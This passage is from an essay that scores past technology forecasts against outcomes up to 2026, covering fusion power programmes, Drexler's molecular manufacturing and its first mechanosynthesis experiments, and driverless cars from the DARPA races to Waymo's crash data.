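The slower programmes save little or no money, because they must pay scientists and run laboratories for more years. The planners also varied their assumptions about the physics. Under Logic III, poor physics results would delay a tokamak plant only from 1998 to 2005. The planners evidently thought that the date would depend mainly on funding and that the physics would shift it by a few years.

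Congress turned the plan into a law, which President Carter signed in October 1980, but funding fell short. Logic III called for $835 million in 1987 and Logic II for $573 million. OTA, a technology research office that served Congress, put that year's actual budget at $341 million, or roughly $200 million in 1978 dollars, about a quarter of the Logic III figure. Spending was much higher in 1984, at about $300 million in 1978 dollars, but still below Logic II.

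Stephen Dean, who chaired the 1976 planning committee, points out in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that the United States never built another major machine after TFTR. By 1990 American planners were aiming for a demonstration plant in 2020 if the annual budget rose to about $600 million, but the budget did not rise that much. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the programme changed in 1996 from developing energy technology on a schedule to researching plasma science.

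A forecast that depends on funding is wrong only if the plant isn't built despite the funding. Nobody followed Logics II to V, so their dates remain untested. Logic I did apply, and its forecast has held up for fifty years, though "might never" is hard to get wrong. The plan as a whole was more useful than Bhabha's single date because a reader in 1987 could look up the budget and see that 1998 was out of reach.

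Still, the faster dates were probably too early even with the money. The planners meant to decide in 1979 whether to build the next big tokamak. Experiments in the early 1980s showed that a plasma holds its heat less well the harder it is heated, which the planners' main schedule had not allowed for. In 1982 German physicists accidentally discovered *high confinement*, or H-mode, a state that partly makes up for this and begins suddenly above a certain heating power. Nobody could reliably predict that power until 2026, when a Swiss group published a model that calculates it (Lee, 2026, *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*). A machine designed in 1979 might well have missed its target, and its builders would have had to find out why before starting the next.

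### ITER

ITER offers a partial test of the funding explanation, because governments did pay for it. It began with the Reagan–Gorbachev summit of 1985. When the partners agreed to design it in detail in July 1992, they wanted more than 1,000 megawatts of fusion power. The United States later withdrew for several years, and the others halved the power to save money. After a long argument over the site, seven members, including the European Union, China and a returning United States, signed a treaty in 2006. Their official dates have moved as follows:

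| Date set in | First plasma | Deuterium–tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

First plasma has been nine or ten years away each time. The National Academies, which advise the US government, assumed first plasma in 2028 when they estimated that the American share of the cost would be $250 million a year for more than a decade.

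The last delay is smaller than it looks, because the date for deuterium–tritium operation, ITER's purpose, moved by only four years. In the older schedules, first plasma was a brief test of an unfinished machine, followed by years of further assembly. The 2024 schedule skips that test and starts research in 2034 with a more complete machine.

Little of this delay came from physics. Members supply most of their share as finished parts, not cash, and factories in different countries made sections of the vacuum vessel that did not fit together properly. Cooling pipes cracked, and in 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up assembly. ITER had funds and people but weak central authority, because its director could not move a late contract from one member's industry to another's, as Groves could do quickly.

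But this is not a clean test, because ITER's builders also started about thirty years after TFTR's, when many of the people who had built the earlier machines had retired. Poor funding seems to explain why nobody built a successor to TFTR in the 1980s and 1990s, but even with full funding, a plant would probably have arrived well after 1998.

### What arrived in December 2022

The first controlled experiment to give out more fusion energy than went into it used the other approach, lasers. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California points 192 laser beams at a tiny gold can. The can gives off X-rays, which crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of fuel inside it. The US government built the facility mainly to study nuclear weapons without testing them. Its scientists had planned to reach ignition by 2012, but this well-funded project also ran a decade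 late.

On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and the fuel released 3.15:

3.15 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 1.5

The lasers themselves had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid to make that light:

3.15 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.01

The NIF shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, about one per cent of the 300 megajoules the laser used. A power station would also lose energy in turning heat into electricity. At 40 per cent efficiency, 3.15 megajoules would make about 1.3 megajoules of electricity. To break even with the same laser, which delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, each shot would need a gain of about 370 (300 ÷ (2.05 × 0.4) ≈ 366). A more efficient laser would lower that figure a great deal, and NIF's is an old design not built for efficiency. A plant would also have to fire several times a second, while NIF manages about one such shot a day at best.

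The date of fusion's arrival therefore depends on the event:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Fuel heats itself faster than it loses heat (NIF) | 8 August 2021 |
| More fusion energy out than laser energy in (NIF) | 5 December 2022 |
| More electricity out than the whole machine uses | Not yet |
| A plant sells power | Not yet |

Some physicists date fusion ignition to August 2021, when a shot at the US National Ignition Facility met the Lawson criterion. The US National Academies' definition requires the target to release more fusion energy than the laser delivers to it, which first happened in December 2022. In 1955, Homi Bhabha predicted that a method for controlled fusion would be found within two decades. If he meant ignition by the National Academies' definition, he was 47 years out, and if he meant electricity from fusion, his prediction was still unfulfilled in 2026.

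By May 2025, eight NIF shots had passed a gain of 1, and the best, in April 2025, reached 4.13. That was nearly three times the gain achieved in 2022, but the shot still released only about three per cent as much energy as it drew from the grid.

### SPARC

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. It aims to reach a high triple product in a smaller machine than ITER. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field is 12.2 tesla and ITER's is 5.3, so at the same ratio SPARC should produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre (2.3⁴ ≈ 28). The company's magnets use newer superconductors that keep working in much stronger fields.

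In 2021 the company expected SPARC to run in 2025. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article on the company's blog, wrote in August that it would start "in coming months". Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027. The blog is not a neutral source, but outsiders can check the evidence for its case. Reviewers of the early design had worried mainly about the magnets. The company tested a large prototype in 2021 and a second type in 2024, and has since tested 13 of the production magnets. The rest of the design follows decades of tokamak results, including those from MIT's Alcator C-Mod. Graziano (2026), in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, recounts that C-Mod set a record in its last run in 2016.

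SPARC's designers aim for a gain above 10, which leaves a wide margin for error if the goal is only to pass 1. The machine could pass 1 either at full magnetic field with ordinary confinement or at a weaker field with H-mode. SPARC seems to have few open sub-problems before its first demonstration, and a delay of a year or two is ordinary for a project of this size.

The company's power plant, ARC, is due in Virginia in the early 2030s. Investors put in another $1 billion in July (Proctor 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*), and the company has published five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's physics (Proctor 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*). But the 1976 planners thought a demonstration plant needed 21 things, and only four of them were physics. The others included materials, tritium processing and plant maintenance.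 SPARC will not generate electricity, and no fusion machine has yet bred its own tritium, which barely exists in nature.

### Helion

Helion Energy, in Washington state, has promised the earliest date for fusion power. Its machine fires two rings of plasma into each other and squeezes them with a magnetic field. As the plasma expands, it pushes back on the field and drives a current in the coils, so the machine needs no steam turbine. In 2021 the company said its prototype, Polaris, would be able to generate more electricity than it uses as soon as 2024. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from its first plant, Orion, by 2028.

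According to *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026), the goal for Polaris is now only "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which could mean any amount. Helion explained that "net electricity" was not well defined in the industry, although other developers commonly use the term. Orion is now due to "begin initial operations in 2028", a phrase Helion has not defined either. An executive said this summer that the plant would not reach its full power of 50 megawatts in 2028. The Microsoft contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether the plant must supply electricity by then.

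Helion's case depends on how much of its own electricity it can get back. Suppose the machine recovers a fraction *r* of the energy in each pulse and fusion adds *g* times the energy that went in. If it recovers the fusion energy equally well, it comes out ahead when

*r* × (1 + *g*) > 1

With *r* at 95 per cent, *g* need only be a little over 0.05, far less than a steam plant would need. With *r* at 80 per cent, it must be 0.25. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated this year that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". He also said he was pessimistic about every company's prospects of producing electricity. Helion assumes that the fuel nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, but Karl Lackner, a German physicist, found that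 this probably isn't possible in a power plant. Helion replies that it recovers energy before the nuclei cool, and far more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

Published measurements from Polaris could settle much of this, but Helion shares less of its research than its competitors do. The company is also still working to make its electronics more efficient. In October it lined up a possible $175 million federal award for chips that can handle its large electrical pulses with less waste (Stiffler, 2026, *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award*). Despite doubts about the date, investors added $35 million to Helion's latest funding round a week after Neuhauser's article (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

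## Molecular manufacturing, 1981 to 2026

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making things in which very small machines bring reactive molecules together at exact positions, building a product a few atoms at a time. Chemists normally mix their ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. Eric Drexler, who also named exploratory engineering, proposed the idea in 1981 and later called it nanotechnology, a name other scientists then used for quite different research. For more than thirty years, Drexler and his supporters had detailed designs but almost no experiments, whereas fusion researchers could watch the triple product rise from one machine to the next. A team first reported building small patterns of carbon atoms by this method in 2026.

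### From proteins to a desktop factory

Cells already build with atomic precision. A ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order a gene specifies, and the finished chain folds into a particular shape. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular Engineering*, suggested starting with proteins. Once chemists could design their own, they could use them to build machinery that positions reactive groups of atoms, and that machinery could make better machinery. He gave no date for this in his summary.

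In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described the *assembler*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a reference work by two of his supporters, compares it to an industrial robot that controls where and when molecules react. Drexler thought assemblers would transform medicine and open the solar system to settlement, but warned that those able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth.

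Copying mattered because a single assembler would be too slow to make useful amounts of material. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a machine placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. A thousand trillion (10¹⁵) such machines would need less than a minute, and a machine that copies itself would reach that number after about 50 doublings.

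Drexler soon dropped the idea of free-roaming swarms. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a factory. Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology* compares its size to that of a microwave oven. The factory would turn pure chemicals into tiny diamond and sapphire parts, which other machinery would assemble into products.

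### What the calculations show

Heat is an obvious worry, because at room temperature every small object jiggles. If an arm has stiffness *k*, its tip typically strays from its target by

*σ* = √(*k*_B*T* ÷ *k*)

where *k*_B*T*, the thermal energy, is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, *σ* is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. The tip is less likely to be a distance *d* off target than exactly on it, by a factor of

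exp(−*kd*² ÷ 2*k*_B*T*)

At room temperature, the chance that thermal vibration has pushed the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre sideways by more than 0.1 nanometres is about six in a million at any given moment. For 0.2 nanometres, it is about one in 10²¹. An arm a hundred times softer strays ten times as far, typically more than a bond length. That is why Drexler wanted to move from flexible proteins to stiffer materials like diamond.

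Small machines also work quickly, because a part a million times smaller, moving at the same speed, finishes its stroke in a millionth of the time. Drexler concluded that his machines could make bonds about a million times a second, as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

These calculations make a reasonable case that such a factory would work once built. They give much less evidence that the chemistry would work, since an arm that reaches the right place must still release its load, and they don't explain how to build the first machine with existing tools. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, complained that "assembler" was just a name for something nobody knew how to do. He compared discussing assemblers to discussing car production in a world without lathes or welders. Babbage's drawings also omitted manufacturing methods, but his engineer already had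 lathes.

Drexler had an outline of the missing stages. In 2003 he suggested using self-assembly, in which molecules of the right shape stick together without guidance, to build machines that work in liquid. Those machines would give engineers limited control over where reactions happen, which they would use to build better machines. But he had no design for the first stage comparable to his design for the last.

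Congress had asked for a review of the whole field. One chapter, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), considered Drexler's proposals. The committee found that his arguments used accepted science. It thought builders might readily make such structures, but "only by using tools that do not yet exist". Showing by computer that a structure would be stable doesn't tell anyone how to make it, and the committee saw no research plan in the work. It also said nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies such systems would reach. It placed Drexler's work in the same tradition as Tsiolkovsky's 1903 rocket paper and studies of "space elevators", which nobody has built.

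The committee recommended funding experiments that connect to the designs. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler calls this recommendation favourable and says it went against the politics of American science at the time.

### The argument with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. Smalley thought assemblers were impossible, and *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) contains his exchange of letters with Drexler. Smalley had argued that a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

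Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, much as enzymes do. Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and can't make silicon, steel or most of the materials modern technology needs. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and keeping them apart until then would prevent most unwanted reactions.

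Smalley ended his exchange with Drexler in 2003 with a letter telling him that he lived in a pretend world. The letter also contained Smalley's best point, that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. He wrote that the list of reactions that work reliably would be "very, very short". This was a claim about how often a particular operation succeeds, so an experiment could have tested it, but neither man cited one.

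### The dates

Drexler was careful about dates when pressed. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him what to expect by 2010 if the field got the kind of support biotechnology had. Drexler said he could calculate how molecular machinery behaves but not how fast a research programme would overcome a series of challenges. He added that he usually told people fifteen years would not be surprising for major applications. He also co-wrote a chapter for the Foresight Institute that makes the date depend on what people do with their time and resources.

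Other statements were bolder. A database at Elon University records Drexler's 1993 prediction in *Wired* of "remarkable results around 2015", when a million of that year's supercomputers would fit in a pocket. Richard Jones, a British physicist who has followed the field for over twenty years, recalls in *The slow road to digital matter* that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025.

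| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, as a reviewer of *Engines of Creation* reported him | 1986 | Assemblers and their main effects in under 50 years | Open until 2036 |
| Drexler | 1992 | Major applications in 15 years "would not be surprising" | Missed |
| Drexler | 1993 | Devices of molecular size, around 2015 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1999 | Molecular nanotechnology by 2010 | Missed |
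| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 | Missed |
| Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration | 2000s | Three of four stages by 2023, commercial nanofactories by 2030 | First stage partly reached in 2026, on silicon instead of diamond |

Every forecast date for molecular manufacturing that has passed was too early, and the forecasters were all enthusiasts. *Nanotechnology's Spring*, a Works in Progress article about the engineer J. Storrs Hall, gives a forecast of a decade or two if people show enough urgency. Nobody can score that forecast until people agree on what counts as enough urgency.

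The National Research Council's committee instead extrapolated from chipmaking. Chipmakers had been halving the width of the smallest features on a chip about every five years, and the committee said that if this continued, factories would be patterning single atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046. On that trend, the narrowest wires should now be under 6 nanometres wide. They are roughly 10, so progress has slowed, but the trend was still a better guide than the enthusiasts' dates.

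### Placing atoms one at a time

The main tool for moving single atoms is the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. In 1990 IBM researchers used one to spell their company's initials in xenon atoms. The atoms were weakly attached and stayed in place only because the surface was extremely cold. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois used the current from a tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon. In the following decade Australian scientists used this method to place single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal.

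Drexler's method is different because mechanical force has to make the bond, which chemists call *mechanosynthesis*. In 2003, Japanese researchers removed and replaced single silicon atoms by force alone, but nobody had added new material to a structure this way.

Freitas and Merkle's group worked mostly by simulation. One of their tools used two germanium atoms to hold a pair of carbon atoms, which it was meant to leave on a diamond surface. In the simulation the pair bonded to the diamond easily, but pulling the tool away was hard because tearing the carbon off again took less energy than leaving it behind. The germanium tool failed in four simulated trials out of five, and a version with silicon failed every time. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, so it was unclear from the calculations alone whether the most basic step would work.

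Only one experimental team joined them, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had criticised the proposals in 2004. His group began work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had a few blurred images. Researchers can easily restore a blunted probe tip on silicon by pressing it gently into the surface, but on diamond the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon, and the collaboration faded in the early 2010s. In 2023 Moriarty pointed out that nobody had yet assembled even a crude three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

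Meanwhile, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, had hired Freitas and Merkle. Its parent prints Canada's banknotes, and the Canadian government pays part of the cost. The company's scientists solved the problem of the tip by turning the microscope upside down. They scatter specially made molecules on a flat piece of silicon, where each stands on three legs with a cage of carbon atoms on top, like a tiny piece of diamond. A second piece of silicon then comes down to meet them, and the operators build on its flat end. Each molecule serves as both the microscope's tip and a tool that does one job, after which the operators move to a fresh one. Chemists make the tools in bulk, so they are all alike.

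*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) described using such a tool to pull a single hydrogen atom off a chosen spot. Five months later, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reported adding carbon. The team knocked two hydrogen atoms off the silicon to make a reactive site and removed a protective iodine atom from a tool, exposing its pair of carbon atoms. With the voltage off, they brought the tool and the silicon together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they drew back, the tool's bond to the carbon broke and the pair stayed on the silicon.

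| Step | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 | 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 | 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 | 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other | 27 | 32 | 84% |

They also placed nine pairs, 18 atoms in all, in the shape of an X. The patterns lasted for days to weeks at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

These counts are evidence against part of Smalley's last letter, since two molecular objects pushed together in a vacuum, without water or fingers, usually gave the reaction the operators wanted. But Smalley also said the list of reliable reactions would be short, and so far it is. The result also depends heavily on the site. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, without the prepared sticky sites, and it left its carbon behind in only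 107 of 197 attempts. Often it tore out a silicon atom instead. When they shortened the tool's legs and replaced its one germanium atom with carbon, it tore out silicon in all 163 attempts. That makes it useful for carving, and they removed about ten atoms to make an L.

The theory again predicted the details poorly. Cowie and colleagues calculated that, of the two bonds that compete when the tool pulls away, the one that has to break is about 1 per cent stronger than the one that has to hold. Yet the stronger bond was nearly always the one that broke.

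### How far this is from an assembler

The error rate per step is a natural key variable for molecular manufacturing, and these are the first good measurements of it for building with carbon. At a success rate of 93 per cent per placement, the chance of nine in a row without a mistake is 0.93⁹, or about one in two, and the chance of a hundred in a row is about one in 1,400. For an even chance of making a part with 10,000 placements perfectly, the error rate would have to fall to about seven in 100,000, a thousandth of today's 7 per cent. Operators can inspect the work after each step, and Blue and colleagues did remove one stray silicon atom, so an error need not ruin the part. But correcting errors takes time, and each tool works only once.

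Everything the Ottawa team has built lies on a surface and has no function. Chemists made the tools in ordinary flasks, and a laboratory microscope positioned them. An assembler would have to make its own tools and moving parts quickly, in huge numbers and preferably at room temperature. The team has reached a first demonstration of mechanosynthesis, but is still a long way from demonstrating molecular manufacturing. The underlying data are the company's intellectual property, so outsiders will have to repeat the work to check it.

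### Why it took so long

Drexler blames the way the money was spent, saying that people "hijacked" the word nanotechnology to fund research on nanomaterials, such as fine powders and coatings. Keiper noted in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003) that scientists were using one word for two fields, one that might improve the world and one that might remake or destroy it. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that his vision helped launch the multi-billion-dollar US National Nanotechnology Initiative, and that Smalley attacked that vision because he feared for government funding. Smalley did worry that talk of danger would reduce public support for the field.

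Jones doubts this explanation. Proving a Nobel laureate wrong is an excellent way to make a career, and an American dispute did not stop researchers elsewhere. If the technology were easy, someone in China would probably have built it by now. He thinks Drexler's followers underestimated the practical difficulties and took the wrong lesson from biology. Cells prove that molecular machines are possible, but they work very differently from the machines Drexler proposed. In warm water, random motion dominates and surfaces stick together. Cells make use of both effects, with soft parts that change shape and drift until they find each other, whereas Drexler's design relied on stiff parts carried by conveyors.

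A simpler explanation is that very few people worked on molecular manufacturing. Worldwide spending aimed at it was probably $10 million to $100 million a year in the early 2020s, most of it at two companies. The paper by Cowie and colleagues has 47 authors, while the Nanofactory Collaboration had one laboratory that tried diamond for less than a year.

The project also lacked *useful intermediate products*, which are things an unfinished technology can already do for paying customers. Chipmakers got closer to atomic precision with each generation of chips, and sales of each generation paid for the next. Rockets carried warheads and satellites before they carried anyone to the Moon. Nobody is buying eighteen carbon atoms on silicon yet. A technology can do without such products if the remaining work is cheap, as it was for the Wright brothers, or if a government is determined to build it,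 as with the atomic bomb. Molecular manufacturing had neither advantage, and a forecaster in 1992 could have seen that.

More experiments should help separate these explanations. If a lack of money and people was the main obstacle, the Ottawa team's error rates should keep falling and its structures should grow upwards from the surface while the funding lasts. If progress stops at a few dozen atoms despite steady funding, the practical difficulties were worse than Drexler thought. Testing Jones's deeper objection would require a stiff machine with moving parts that works in warm surroundings. The Ottawa results don't test it, because the extreme cold and the vacuum remove the random motion and the water he has in mind. Drexler's sealed desktop factories would also keep water out, so the objection is stronger against Kurzweil's robots in the bloodstream. The explanation about useful products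 would gain support if investment jumped once somebody found a use for small patterns, perhaps in the silicon-based quantum devices that Cowie and colleagues mention.

### What arrived instead

Scientists who copied biology more closely have done better. The chemist Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology, in which strands of DNA fold into shapes that a designer has specified. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular motors. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 reached people's cells inside tiny particles that assemble themselves, which Jones counts among his "soft machines". These particles are the closest thing to a medical nanobot that anyone has deployed. Each of these technologies had uses long before it could do everything its inventors hoped.

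Protein design, the starting point of Drexler's 1981 paper, has arrived too. Drexler writes that it proved possible but remarkably difficult, and that forty years of disappointing progress ended when AI systems such as AlphaFold learned to predict and design protein shapes. He believes this has reopened his original path, though several more generations of materials and devices must follow the first protein machines. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to determine how fast the work goes.

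Jones doubts that AI will help much. If politics had been the real obstacle, he says, fast AI research might overcome it, but if the idea rests on a misreading of biology, it's not clear what AI can do. Drexler's protein route partly meets this objection, because its first machines would be made of biological materials. The two disagree about the next stage, when those soft machines would have to build stiff ones. Better design software may also fail to speed up the slowest work. Researchers at Nottingham spent ten months trying to see a diamond surface clearly, and a better design for the tool would not have helped.

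## Driverless cars, 2004 to 2026

Unlike molecular manufacturing, driverless cars had working prototypes, rich companies competing to finish them, and an obvious market. The people running those companies still got the dates badly wrong. As early as 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour.

### The races and Google's cars

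In 2000 the US Congress set a goal for a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to operate without crews by 2015. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to speed progress by offering $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert on its own. In the March 2004 race, the best entry got stuck after a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 six vehicles finished a 60-mile course through mock city streets on a closed air base, which they shared with human drivers and each other.

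Google started its own project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. Its early target was to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without the driver taking over, and the engineers managed it in under two years. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of Google's cars, about nine years before regular passengers there could do the same.

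### What the companies promised

These are some of the best-known dated forecasts from the period:

| Who | When and where | Forecast | On the road that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012, signing of California's driverless-car law | Ordinary people can experience it within five years | 2017: selected Phoenix families rode with an employee at the wheel |
| Nissan | August 2013, company announcement | Commercially viable self-driving cars by 2020 | Driver assistance only |
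| BMW | July 2016, announcement with Intel and Mobileye | A fully automated car in production by 2021 | A new electric model with driver assistance |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016, company announcement | A taxi with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers; Ford shut the venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016, online essay | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | A tiny share |
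| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016, press call | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
| General Motors | November 2017, investor presentation | Robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | No public service until 2022 |

Brin's forecast came closest to being right, if a ride with an employee at the wheel counts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor, keeps a longer chart of 20 such forecasts by executives. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 18 of the 20 as past their target dates and none as having come true. Brooks defines "driverless" strictly, but the forecasts by Nissan, BMW and Ford would also fail under a looser definition. At the end of 2021, the only driverless taxi service open to the American public was in the Phoenix area, and it belonged to Waymo, formerly Google's project.

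### Why a good demonstration proves little

Suppose a car would crash on average once every 1,000 miles if nobody intervened. Its chance of completing a 20-mile demonstration without crashing is *e*^(−20/1,000), or 98 per cent. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, so a car that almost always passes the demonstration could crash some 500 times as often as a human driver. A team can also choose the route and repeat it until the car succeeds.

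Most miles are easy to drive, and the remaining danger comes from many situations that are each rare, so fixing one hardly reduces it. In San Francisco, Brooks once had to stand in front of an empty Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a delivery lorry with a nine-foot load sticking out. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and turned round. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to a remote employee for confirmation. This was a sensible precaution on an ordinary day, but that day the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights, the requests piled up, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions until the company paused the service.

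Deaths are rarer still, and Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the policy research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet must drive to show that it causes no more of them than people do. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no worse than *F*, the clean record must be so long that a fleet with exactly that rate would achieve it only 5 per cent of the time:

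(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *F*)

In 2013 Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so *F* is 0.0000000109 and

*n* ≈ 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles, the distance they would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Google's cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Even with no deaths, that distance could rule out only fatality rates above about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

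The 275 million miles is also the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Measuring a fatality rate like that of human drivers to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles, and reliably detecting that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes 11 billion.

RAND's calculation gives the distance a company's cars must drive to prove they are safe, but it does not predict when they will be good enough. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate for reported injuries. But before about 2016 no company's cars had driven far enough to show even that, and executives who announced dates were judging from how well the cars handled normal traffic.

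### Brooks's forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a table of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. He argued that thirty years of research had gone mainly into the task of driving, that engineers had done little work on picking up and dropping off passengers, and that problems with regulation, liability and the cost of sensors would take time to solve.

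| Event | Not before | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| A motorway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | None yet |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Reached in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 14 cities by September 2026 |
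| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the passenger likes, in a limited area | 2032 | Much like Waymo's San Francisco service by the end of 2024 |

The dates come from Brooks's original post, though the 2026 scorecard gives the first as 2021. Brooks correctly predicted that the service would spread slowly, but it worked sooner than he expected. He concedes that Waymo in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the service he did not expect before 2032, but he does not count it as driverless because the cars can request help from people.

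The table somewhat overstates Brooks's skill as a forecaster, because a forecast of "not before 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. His forecast for the reserved lane has been correct for five years, during which nobody has shown interest in building one. Still, the executives could have worded their forecasts just as cautiously, but chose not to.

Brooks wrote that cars were thought to need remote help every few miles. California's regulator now publishes a count of stops for remote assistance. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.9 such stops per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. The count leaves out briefer requests that don't stop the car, so Brooks could still be right about those. Waymo says that the helpers supply information and the car still does the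 driving. An outside audit agreed that this counts as autonomous by the industry's standards.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo publishes its crash record for five areas, compared with that of human drivers on the same kinds of streets in those areas. The fleet sizes below are Bloomberg's estimates, as listed in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), and Waymo has not confirmed them.

| Area | Public service began | Cars, September 2026 | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Human drivers |
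|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | Over 500 | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 2022 | Over 1,200 | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | Over 900 | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 2024, limited | Over 300 | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 2025 | Over 200 | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Across the five areas, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had. They had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. These are Waymo's own comparisons, though other researchers can check them against federal crash reports. They exclude motorways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

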